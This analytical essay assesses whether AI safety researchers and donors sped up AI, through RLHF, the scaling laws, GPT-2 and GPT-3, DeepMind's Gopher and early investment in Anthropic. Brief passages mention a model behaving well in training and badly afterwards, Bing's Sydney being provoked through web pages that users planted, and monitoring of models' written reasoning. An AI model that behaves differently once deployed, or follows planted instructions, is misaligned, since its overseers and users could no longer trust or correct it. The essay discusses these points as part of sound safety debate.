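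Ngo thinks that the InstructGPT paper refutes Christiano. Its most famous result is that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to those of a model with 175 billion. Ngo believes the larger model had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. If it had, RLHF would have been worth more than a hundredfold increase in size, on top of what supervised fine-tuning could achieve through imitation.

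This is a misreading, because the larger model was plain GPT-3, which had learned only to predict text. The mistake is easy to make because the graph that Ngo cites compares every model with a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, which Ouyang and colleagues used only as a baseline. They reported that people preferred the small model to plain GPT-3, even when they gave GPT-3 some worked examples to help it follow instructions.

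The small model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning before RLHF, so people's preference for it reflects both stages of training. Comparing models of the same size is a better test. People preferred the full-sized InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, and to the supervised model 73.4 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. RLHF clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning for these users' requests, but these figures don't show that the improvement was worth a hundredfold increase in size.

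Even the 73.4 per cent figure may overstate how well the method works. Beth Barnes, another AI safety researcher, suggested to Ngo that the model had been fitted too closely to the tastes of contractors, who also judged the results. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, but later conceded that it could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested for this problem by hiring a second group of contractors who had supplied no training data. This group's preferences were similar, so the model had not merely learned the quirks of the first 40 people, but it could still have picked up habits that please contractors in general. The researchers suspected, for example, that it hedged too much because they had told the contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty.

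Another of their experiments supports Christiano's case. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each, and both versions did slightly worse than the supervised model trained on 13,000 requests. The public collections were mostly tasks that are easy to mark, while most users wanted help with writing and brainstorming. Evidently, a company that knew what its customers wanted could improve its model a great deal by imitation alone.

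OpenAI trained its next model, text-davinci-002, to imitate answers that people had written and model outputs that people had rated highly. For text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the newer model was a real but modest improvement. Another participant in the discussion had failed to get convincing conversations out of the older model, and noticed on the day ChatGPT came out that ChatGPT was much better. Neither observation isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the data or other parts of the training. The older model also depended on human ratings, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of reinforcement learning than of the value of human feedback.

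Christiano's main opponent in this discussion was Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. Habryka thought the average quality of answers was the wrong measure, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers, and controversial outputs had been the biggest problem for earlier chatbots. He pointed to Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka believed Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, and he called the result "economically unviable".

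Sydney is weak evidence, although Ngo still relied on it in 2026. Habryka was going by an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the supervised training badly, because Sydney repeated itself in a way that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages for it to find, which made it easier to provoke than an ordinary chatbot.

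DeepMind's experience with RLHF was more favourable. Irving moved there from OpenAI and led the development of a chatbot called Sparrow. Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who had expected the method to fail because it seemed too easy, but who concluded that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." His initial doubt gives this conclusion some weight. But he was comparing Sparrow with "raw networks", so his remark doesn't show how well DeepMind could have done with supervised fine-tuning.

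The evidence suggests that RLHF made ChatGPT noticeably better and easier to control, but that OpenAI could have built a usable chatbot without it. ChatGPT also benefited from an underlying language model much stronger than the original GPT-3, and anyone could use it for free, in ordinary conversation. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. No one knows whether a somewhat worse chatbot would have spread as fast, and estimates of RLHF's effect on the pace of AI depend heavily on what they assume about this.

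### From a better chatbot to a speed-up in weeks

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, on RLHF and early language models, put him among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of one per cent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

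Habryka thought ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft, and he compared its effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

Christiano called the figure unreasonable and asked how much money there was to explain. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft. He guessed that the total could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. Products could then account for differences of $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be between 8 and 20 per cent of that. Another participant thought the total was much too high. He calculated that a company would have to hire about 55,000 people to spend $50 billion on AI in a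 year, when the largest technology companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. If the total were smaller, an extra $10 billion would be a proportionally larger increase and harder to credit to a single product.

Christiano hadn't realised how broadly Habryka was counting investment. Once he did, he was happy to accept that ChatGPT might have raised it by 2 to 5 per cent, since $10 billion is that share of Habryka's totals. He thought an increase that size would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks.

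Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, compared with Christiano's one to two. Much of the difference came from his belief that the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly than most AI investment into building AI with general human-level abilities, and would therefore do three to five times as much to speed it up. Applying that multiplier to Christiano's estimate gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies much more drastically. He said he was hugely uncertain about the figure behind the multiplier.

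| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's effect on AI investment | 2–5% more, on Habryka's broad definition | about $10 billion more |
| Speed-up from ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's effect | small | at least half |
| Speed-up from RLHF | a few days, for his own work on RLHF and language models | at least 4–8 weeks, if half of ChatGPT's effect |

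The top of Habryka's range looks too high. Christiano argued that ChatGPT had such an impact because the public had not noticed how good language models had become, and that people would probably have found out when OpenAI released GPT-4, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT's launch. If Christiano was right, the launch brought the rush of investment forward by about 15 weeks. It would have brought powerful AI forward by less, because chips and research would have kept improving during those weeks anyway. He may have been wrong, because OpenAI could have offered GPT-4 mainly to software developers, and the public might then have taken longer to notice.

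Christiano also objected that Habryka's way of counting would add up to many times the investment that existed. He argued that if ChatGPT was credited with $10 billion of investment, similar or larger sums should be credited to GPT-3, GPT-4, better chips, the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, and the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

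Christiano later noticed a flaw in this objection. When many independent causes push a total up or down, some of them cancel out, and statisticians add the squares of their typical effects instead of the effects themselves. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each have an effect of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's figure was therefore possible even if dozens of other things mattered just as much. Habryka agreed that he too had been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly.

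The causes of ChatGPT's success weren't independent, though. Suppose ChatGPT needed both a strong language model and RLHF to attract the $10 billion. If either had been missing, none of the money would have come, so each made a difference of $10 billion. One funder could correctly count $10 billion against its support for RLHF, and another could correctly count the same $10 billion against its support for the language model. But adding the two figures would give $20 billion, when ChatGPT attracted only $10 billion.

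An estimate of acceleration in weeks leaves out the effects of having more companies in the race, which worried Habryka at least as much as the lost weeks. He thought that Microsoft and Google were less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and that governments would find it harder to regulate AI once two companies that large had committed to it. Another participant replied that large companies often welcome regulation because they can bear its costs more easily than small competitors can, and that ordinary people alarmed by sudden progress might demand it.

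The estimates imply that Open Philanthropy is responsible for a fairly small speed-up. If it bears a quarter of the responsibility for RLHF, matching its share of donations from 2017 to 2019, it accounts for about a day of the speed-up on Christiano's figures and one to two weeks on Habryka's. A quarter is probably too much, because investors paid for the later stages. Christiano thought critics had a stronger case against safety-minded researchers' work on training large language models than against RLHF.

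### What alignment research gained

Christiano never regarded RLHF as a complete solution. People can't reliably judge work they don't understand, and a model might behave well during training and badly afterwards. He hoped to address the first problem through scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily judge unaided. In debate, one such method, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person decides between them. In amplification, another method, AI assistants help a person by answering parts of a hard question. Both need a way to train AI on scarce and expensive judgements, which RLHF provided.

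Christiano also thought that researchers would learn more from building a basic method and watching it fail than from predicting its failures in theory. The copied sentences in the 2019 summaries support him, because researchers found a real weakness in human judgement by training a model on it. He added that engineers gained experience they would need for any later method, and that a community that avoided everything commercially useful would be badly prepared to put its ideas into practice. He also argued that early progress reduces an overhang, meaning unused potential that could allow a sudden jump later.

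Ngo replies that the promised next step hardly happened. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither got very far. He thinks the engineering work on RLHF differed little from what a far-sighted person who only wanted more capable AI would have done. He also distrusts Christiano's retrospective, which originally didn't mention ChatGPT and left out the striking results of the InstructGPT paper, which Christiano co-authored.

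Christiano conceded part of this in 2023. He had expected debate and similar methods to start producing interesting results with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he underestimated the model size required by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up research worked poorly with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He considered this the best argument that his work had little impact, because researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked at a smaller scale. For a funder, this is a more serious criticism than a speed-up of a few days, since it suggests the main expected benefit of doing the work early was small.

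Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight, defended the decision to start with RLHF. He argued that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they couldn't have known whether the debate had helped or the model had just benefited from human judgements. He also thought Ngo had assumed that the benefits of practical alignment research were close to zero without examining them. Marks thinks today's AI systems could do much more damage but mostly don't. He works for a company that Ngo criticises, and his research builds on Christiano's, but his point about experiments is a good one.

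Ngo's complaint is mainly about trust. He thinks researchers accepted convenient arguments for work they already wanted to do, and that people who repeatedly achieve the opposite of their stated aims shouldn't receive great power. He doesn't claim to know that accelerating AI was bad for the world, so his essay is more useful to a donor judging people than to one adding up harms.

Ngo softened his criticism somewhat when a reader told him that Eliezer Yudkowsky had praised a follow-up paper on summaries. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long been one of the harshest critics of AI companies, was pleased that the researchers had realised that training would break down if they pushed it too far, and had measured how far they could go. Ngo called this surprising and useful evidence, and said it might move him a little towards thinking that RLHF was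 a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

Christiano's predictions also matter in judging his skill. Habryka remembered warning people for two years before ChatGPT that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling AI. He recalled that Christiano had doubted this, reasoning that companies would already be working on the method if it were so valuable. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering. If he isn't, the episode should make a donor cautious about the argument that a discovery can't be commercially important because no company has pursued it yet.

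### RLHF in 2026

Human comparisons now play a smaller part in training than they did in 2022. Ngo describes how Anthropic began to replace human raters with AI systems, in a method called Constitutional AI, and then gave AI more and more of the evaluation. Developers can check answers to many mathematics and programming problems automatically, without a rater. Human judgement remains useful for qualities that are harder to check, such as tone and helpfulness.

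Training on AI feedback uses most of the same methods as RLHF, but an AI does the judging instead of people. Christiano says he and his colleagues discussed this possibility at the time, expecting that AI might one day predict human judgements well enough to make new ones unnecessary. The early research therefore deserves some credit for later progress in both safety and capabilities, though less as companies add their own methods.

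Scalable oversight is now attracting the same criticism as RLHF. To train AI on work that is hard to mark, such as a report on a complicated incident, companies need reliable judgements of that work. Ngo expects the difficulty of judging such work to become the next big obstacle to greater capabilities. He fears that researchers will learn to judge it well enough to train today's models, but not well enough to supervise much stronger ones. Marks agrees that progress in alignment will almost inevitably make AI easier to sell, and says that some of his own team's work does so. He doesn't think this is a decisive objection, because methods that solve the deeper problems of alignment would probably make ordinary products better too.

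## Safety researchers and the scaling of language models

RLHF needed a strong language model to start from. OpenAI built such models by scaling, which means training much the same design with more parameters, more text and more computing power. Several people who led this work were at OpenAI because they worried about the dangers of AI. The immediate aim was greater capability, so this was direct capabilities work even when people did it for safety reasons.

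### What the scaling laws measured

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Researchers score it by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with scale. They trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text. The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computing power, provided that a shortage of the other two was not holding the model back. Under a power law, each doubling cuts the loss by the same proportion, however large the model already is. For parameters, they found

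L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076,

where N leaves out the parameters that represent the vocabulary and the positions of words. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95.

The formula gives a loss of 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, and 1.60 for one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. Making the model more than a hundred times larger therefore only doubles the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that it assigns to the correct token, from about 10 to 20 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the text and on how the researchers divide it into tokens.

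The gains were also very predictable, which mattered more to anyone planning a large project. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend flattening at the largest sizes they tried, though they noted that it eventually must. The network's shape made little difference. They also calculated that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and use less than twice as much data.

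These results could redirect other laboratories because they made a very expensive experiment less risky. Managers who had to approve a model a hundred times larger than the last one could estimate its loss from cheap small models, and they had evidence that they didn't need a new algorithm first. The formula didn't predict whether a lower loss would make the model useful enough to sell, so a sceptical manager still had grounds to refuse.

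*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) credits Hestness and colleagues with finding predictable scaling in several areas of deep learning in 2017, and Kaplan and colleagues with the first systematic study for language models. Another group would probably have done the language-model study before long, although Kaplan's paper appeared about two years after Hestness's.

### Why safety staff wanted larger models

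The first GPT was mainly the work of Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever. Dario Amodei, who oversaw much of OpenAI's safety research, then pushed for the larger GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, Radford gathered a bigger and more varied collection of text, and Amodei and other safety researchers trained a series of larger models on it.

The safety researchers' first reason for scaling language models was that their research needed better models. Amodei told Hao in 2019 that he wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", strong enough for a meaningful conversation about human values (Hao's book, quoted in *What just happened?*). Geoffrey Irving and his colleagues had struggled to get smaller models to follow instructions. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about DeepMind, Irving recalls that they then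 decided "let's just make the language models stronger".

The safety researchers who supported scaling were right that the existing models were too weak. But even GPT-3 was too weak for most research on debate and similar methods, so scaling helped safety research less in 2020 than they had expected.

They also thought that someone would build such models anyway. Around 2018, Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document on what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis, which held that existing methods would keep improving as developers scaled them up. Anyone who believed this would expect other laboratories to discover it too. Hao reports that OpenAI repeatedly justified building more powerful models by saying that human-level AI was inevitable and that the experience would prepare the company and society for it.

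If powerful models were coming anyway, it seemed to matter who had them first. According to Hao, Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that careful people would have time to make a model safe before less careful rivals caught up. Ngo understands that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China. Some people at OpenAI also argued that early scaling would reduce an overhang of unused hardware.

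Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 of the chips in a computer that Microsoft was about to supply, when researchers thought a few dozen chips were a lot. The chips were Nvidia's most powerful. Some colleagues doubted that the plan would work, and others preferred to scale up more gradually. Hao reports that Amodei prevailed with the support of Sutskever, who wanted to test his own ideas about scaling, and of Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, who wanted to raise the company's profile and take the biggest possible gamble. OpenAI's leaders therefore had reasons to scale that had nothing to do with safety. Without Amodei, the company would probably still have built larger models, but perhaps in smaller steps.

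The safety researchers at OpenAI did not all agree about scaling. Mallaby writes that the aggressive scaling favoured by Amodei, Irving and Christiano became "the starting gun in a destabilizing AI race". But Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, the episode Mallaby was describing. Ngo's understanding is that Christiano opposed the strategy inside OpenAI, while Irving supported it. Ngo joined the company only in 2021, so he did not see these arguments himself. Still, a funder's critics shouldn't treat OpenAI's safety researchers as a group that chose scaling together.

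### Publishing the recipe

A lead gives careful people extra time only if their rivals don't learn how to catch up. OpenAI published the scaling laws in January 2020. In June it announced a commercial service that let outside developers use GPT-3, and it described the model in a paper the same year. Amodei does not seem to have wanted GPT-3 released so quickly. Hao reports that Amodei and others complained to individual directors that Altman had already settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 while letting dissenters think they had a say.

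It is less clear whether Amodei wanted to publish the scaling laws. In *What just happened?*, Ngo originally contrasted him with researchers who had kept quiet about discoveries that might speed up AI, and wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even this paper. Commenters countered that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and that a well-placed source had said some years earlier that Amodei opposed publishing it.

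Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's view from Amodei's roles as team leader and the paper's senior author. He doubted that a paper could come out against the team leader's wishes, and suspected that the source was being too kind to Amodei. But he accepted that his claim no longer had enough support, and retracted it.

The retraction leaves the question open. The six-month delay does not show who asked for it, and the report of Amodei's opposition is anonymous and second-hand. The paper states only that he "provided guidance throughout the project". This evidence is too weak for a donor to hold the publication against Amodei's judgement or to give him credit for resisting it.

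The paper's separate effect on the race may also have been modest. Ngo thinks it did a lot to convince academic researchers that human-level AI was plausible. But OpenAI showed GPT-3 publicly five months later, and anyone who tried it had much the same reason to believe this. Since OpenAI was going to release GPT-3 anyway, holding the paper back would mainly have denied rivals some months of warning and a guide to dividing their budgets.

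### Irving and the start of Gopher

DeepMind heard the case for scaling before the paper came out, because Irving moved there in October 2019. Its most senior researchers then expected progress to come from new algorithms and from agents that learned by acting in simulated worlds. Ngo, who was working there, remembers a secretive team building a huge virtual world called Gaia, in which agents were supposed to develop intelligence partly by hunting and eating one another. DeepMind had given relatively little attention to the first GPT or even GPT-2.

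Irving circulated a paper he had written at OpenAI, "Language Is Enough". Demis Hassabis thought that a model trained only on text would be limited because it had no experience of the physical world. Irving answered that the people who wrote the text had that experience, and that their language captured what they had learned from it. According to Mallaby, Irving also knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He could not tell his new colleagues this directly, but he could tell them they needed to do better.

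In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, which eventually had 280 billion parameters. Others later took over the scaling work, while Irving moved on to the chatbot Sparrow. Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance" at DeepMind. Hao puts more weight on GPT-3, which she says led the laboratory to commit more resources to language models. Both accounts can be true, but if GPT-3 alone would have led DeepMind to do so, Irving probably brought its programme forward by months rather than years.

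Gopher also weakens the argument that rivals would have scaled language models anyway, because a safety researcher from OpenAI helped to start the work at DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI's founders had most wanted to challenge. Ngo similarly argues that the "someone else" who would supposedly have built ChatGPT was often another person worried about AI safety. People who know one another and share these worries might have agreed to wait, but their agreement would not have bound Google's other researchers, Facebook or companies in China.

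Some researchers at DeepMind argued that language models were a safer route to powerful AI than agents trained by reinforcement learning. Ngo doubts their sincerity, because all three leading companies went on to apply reinforcement learning to their language models. That is weak evidence of insincerity, since a model that first learns from human writing may still be safer than an agent that learns everything by trial and error. Sam Marks of Anthropic, replying to Ngo, agreed that language models were safer than the likely alternatives, noting that they write out something close to their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. If scaling led the field away from more dangerous designs, that benefit should be counted along with the speed-up in capabilities.

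Irving later left DeepMind for the UK's AI Security Institute. Explaining the move, he wrote that technical safety work in AI companies improves safety but also "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks, and still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". The admission is important because Irving did this work himself, though he did not call it a mistake.

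### Ellen's charge

In 2025, Remmelt Ellen, who has supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, made the harshest case against this work. He argued that by scaling GPT, Amodei and his colleagues shortened the time to powerful AI so much that nothing else they did could make up for it, and he made the same charge about their founding of Anthropic. He guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's circle had removed most of the obstacles.

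Ellen drew much of his evidence from Hao, who found that other companies were slow to follow. Google had invented the transformer, but its leaders did not accept a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Facebook's leaders turned down researchers who asked for more resources after GPT-3. The large Chinese companies treated language models as one research project among many.

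GPT-2 also helped OpenAI fund GPT-3. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers showed an enlarged version of GPT-2 to Bill Gates, the last important sceptic at Microsoft about investing in the company. OpenAI's game-playing programs and robotic hand had not much impressed him. The demonstration persuaded him just enough, and the deal that followed gave OpenAI the computer it used for GPT-3.

Hao concluded that only OpenAI could have started the race to build enormous models. Ngo thinks she is wrong because she doesn't take Moore's law, the long-running fall in the cost of computing, seriously enough. As computing became cheaper, more groups could have afforded to train a model the size of GPT-3. Google researchers had also trained transformers on large amounts of text, producing influential language models such as BERT in 2018.

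Moore's law is a good reply to Hao but a weaker one to Ellen. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years, and no rival would have spent more than a quarter of what OpenAI spent on GPT-3. A rival would then have had to wait four years for the cost to halve twice, or almost seven years if it would have spent only a tenth of what OpenAI did. The real delay would have been shorter, because better methods also cut costs and research budgets were growing. Cheaper hardware makes it very likely that somebody would have built such a model, but possibly several years later.

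One commenter on *What just happened?* thought that Ngo had exaggerated the harm, because other organisations had been scaling up AI since 2012. Yet the same commenter estimated that the whole safety community had accelerated AI by at most 24 to 48 months. Ellen's estimate of "at least a few years" for a ChatGPT-like product is similar, so people on opposite sides can accept similar figures for the speed-up. As with the launch of ChatGPT, the speed-up to powerful AI would be shorter than the speed-up to the product.

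Ellen's comparison with safety work is much less convincing. He left out the details of technical safety research because he thought they carried "little to no weight". He saw no breakthrough that could justify the speed-up, and he believes nobody can keep fully autonomous AI under control for long. If safety research is worth almost nothing, even a speed-up of a few days outweighs it. Readers who think the research has some value need an estimate of that value, which Ellen did not give. He did warn that his essay was not a balanced analysis.

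An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company. The employee also rejected the suggestion that Anthropic had published no important safety research, but had no time for a detailed reply. This is reason for caution about Hao's account of Anthropic, but it does little to settle what happened earlier at OpenAI.

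Ellen thinks Amodei's circle should have refused to go further after seeing the first GPT, even if refusing had forced them out of the company. A refusal would probably have slowed OpenAI down, because Amodei led the effort and his team supplied much of the skill. But Sutskever, Radford, Brockman and Altman would still have been at OpenAI. A sensible record would therefore count the delay a refusal would have caused, which must be smaller than the whole effect of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

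### What belongs in a funder's record

Open Philanthropy's grant helped pay for OpenAI's work while it was building GPT-2. GPT-2 then helped OpenAI secure Microsoft's money for GPT-3. If Open Philanthropy gets credit for Redwood Research's later influence, then by the same reasoning it bears some responsibility for both models. Its share is small, because OpenAI could probably have replaced most of the money and Open Philanthropy did not choose the project.

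One of the grant's defenders estimated the speed-up from OpenAI's safety-motivated staff at six months to three years, and he was thinking mainly of language models. A critic who attributes part of that speed-up to the grant has therefore already counted scaling and should not subtract a separate amount for it. If the funder bears 5 per cent of the responsibility for the speed-up, it can also claim about 5 per cent of any benefit from having language models instead of more dangerous designs.

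Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board throughout the period in which it built GPT-2, planned GPT-3, published the scaling laws and began selling access to its models. These were among OpenAI's most important decisions, and influence over such decisions was the main reason for the grant. The grant's two technical advisers at OpenAI also seem to have disagreed about scaling, so Karnofsky was well placed to hear both sides. There is little public evidence of whether he did, or of what he advised. His account of this would be more useful to a donor deciding whether to trust the same people's judgement again than a more precise estimate of what the $30 million bought.

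Gopher is different because DeepMind paid for it and no safety funder appears to have had a direct part in it. It matters to funders mainly because Coefficient Giving treats jobs at companies such as Google DeepMind as a sign of success. By that measure, Irving's move to DeepMind in 2019 would have looked like a success for safety, but within about a year he was helping to build the company's first large language model.

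## Safety donors as investors in Anthropic

In 2021 Dario Amodei and six colleagues from OpenAI, several of whom had worked on GPT-3 and the scaling laws, founded a rival company, Anthropic. They said they would put safety first, and they raised their first funding partly from people who also paid for alignment research. These donors bought shares that have since become very valuable, whereas Open Philanthropy could never profit from its grant to OpenAI. The donors can cite the safety work they fund with their gains as an offset to any harm their investment did, but they also have a financial reason to believe it did none.

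### From $124 million to a public company

Amodei approached Jaan Tallinn and others for investment in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). That May, Anthropic announced a first round of $124 million, which Tallinn led. Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation now called Polaris Ventures, also invested. Remmelt Ellen, the critic who blames Amodei's circle for scaling GPT, writes that Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

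Anthropic raised $580 million in a second round in April 2022. It named Sam Bankman-Fried, head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead investor, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX supplied $500 million, or 86 per cent of the round, for shares without voting rights. Bankman-Fried was then a major donor to AI safety. But FTX went bankrupt that November, and its administrators later sold the shares to repay creditors, so the proceeds from the largest of these early stakes did not fund safety research.

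The other early investors made very large gains. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, as Singh reports in *Anthropic*. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17, according to InternetUA's *Сім засновників Anthropic стали казково багатими* (2026). At the closing price, 0.1% of the company was worth about $1.75 billion. According to Forbes.kz, Anthropic made Tallinn a billionaire.

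Grants through Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, but he also holds cryptocurrency, so outsiders can't tell which grants, if any, his gains from Anthropic paid for. When Ellen asked in 2025 why the fund did not give more, Tallinn blamed crypto prices and the difficulty of turning his assets into cash. He added that the fund's public list covered only about half of his giving. Shares in a private company are difficult to sell, so much of his gain from Anthropic probably remained on paper until the company went public.

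### Tallinn's defence

In the same exchange with Ellen, Tallinn explained his investment by describing his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said he was open to improving it.

He thought critics were wrong to imply that AI would have advanced much more slowly without his money, because prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds. If he had declined to invest, venture capitalists would probably have financed Anthropic from the start, as they did other companies founded by people from OpenAI, and perhaps on better terms for the founders. As he understood it, Amodei and his colleagues turned to investors like him because they didn't want the profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. He acknowledged that having "aligned" investors might have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff.

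If Tallinn is right, his investment mainly changed who owned the shares, so a profit that would have gone to a venture capital firm went instead to someone who gives large sums to safety research. Ellen conceded much of this and agreed that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars elsewhere. But if Tallinn's money was completely replaceable, he can't also claim much credit for the company's early caution. If patient investors gave Anthropic the freedom to put research ahead of products, they made a difference, and they share some responsibility for what the company did next.

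Tallinn also argued that he gives more when he is richer, and that his giving is needed more if AI advances quickly. Shares in AI companies do best in that case, so they provide money when it is most useful. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each $1 million of safety grants does two units of good if progress is fast and one if it is slow. A donor can put $10 million into an ordinary fund, which grows to $20 million either way, or into AI shares, which grow to $40 million if progress is fast and become worthless if it is slow. Both investments are worth $20 million on average, but grants from the ordinary fund do an average of 0.5 × 2 × 20 + 0.5 × 1 × 20 = 30 units of good, while grants from the AI shares do 0.5 × 2 × 40 = 40.

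This is a good reason to own AI shares, but not necessarily to finance a new AI company. A donor could get similar protection by buying shares in Google or the chipmaker Nvidia from other investors, which would give neither company any new money. However, the donor would have missed most of Anthropic's rise. Tallinn's argument is strongest when the early investment earns far more than the alternatives and the company would have raised the money anyway.

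The gains may also arrive too late to help much. *Suosnivač Skypea i ulagač u AI* (Koprek, 2026) reports that Tallinn warned in December 2026 that humanity could die out within the next few years. If he is right, safety researchers have little time left to spend the money. A grant in 2021 could have trained someone who would now have five years' experience. The later sum may be a hundred times larger, but good projects may not be able to absorb all of it in the time that remains.

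### Wei Dai's refusal

Tallinn conceded that the objection to investing in AI is fair from the perspective of functional decision theory (FDT). Under ordinary causal reasoning, an investor considers what would change if he alone stayed out, which may be very little. Under FDT, he should choose as though he were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. If every safety-minded investor who thought like Tallinn had refused, the effect on Anthropic could have been much larger than that of his refusal alone.

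Even then, most venture capitalists would have been willing to invest, because they don't reason like Tallinn. Anthropic would more likely have lost goodwill than money. Ellen thought it could have lost much of its support if safety-minded people had opposed it together, although he accepted that they would also have lost any profits and their influence over the company.

As an example of this kind of reasoning, Tallinn pointed to Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on a related decision theory, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Dai replied that he did not endorse using such theories here. He was very confused about how to apply them in practice, and his best guess was that human decisions have very little of the logical connection the theories require. Another participant suspected that a person's choices might be linked to those of few others beyond copies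 of that person in other universes, because people differ so much in values, risk tolerance and views about AI.

Dai declined to invest because he didn't want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans and its views on safety, or to become personally involved in something he thought increased the risk of catastrophe. He also worried that owning shares would bias what he thought and said about the company.

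These reasons are harder for Tallinn to answer because they do not depend on what other investors would have done. A young safety researcher may see Tallinn's investment as a recommendation to work at Anthropic, but would learn very little about that from a venture capitalist's. Tallinn agreed that this had given him pause. He had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around the time he invested. Looking back, he still did not think the world would obviously be better if he had declined, though he accepted that the difference might not be visible yet.

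Critics can judge the safety-minded investors as a group without FDT. Tallinn observed that his policy resembles those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Such people know one another, share advisers and notice what the others do. If Tallinn had publicly refused to invest and explained why, he might have changed some of their minds.

As a compromise, Ellen suggested that investors who have doubts about a company but expect others to fund it anyway could publish their concerns before investing. Engineers thinking of joining would then know what to watch for, and outsiders could hold the executives to account. An investor would risk little by doing this except perhaps the founders' goodwill, and it would address much of Dai's worry that investing signals approval.

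### The disputed promise about the frontier

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic had agreed not to advance the frontier, meaning the most capable AI yet built. One participant in the 2025 discussion reported that Moskovitz had sincerely believed this was an explicit policy. When the participant mentioned it to several Anthropic employees at a social event, some replied that it had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have described the company's priorities a couple of years earlier. Moskovitz's belief and the employees' reply are both reported second-hand, so they don't establish what Anthropic's leaders told investors in 2021.

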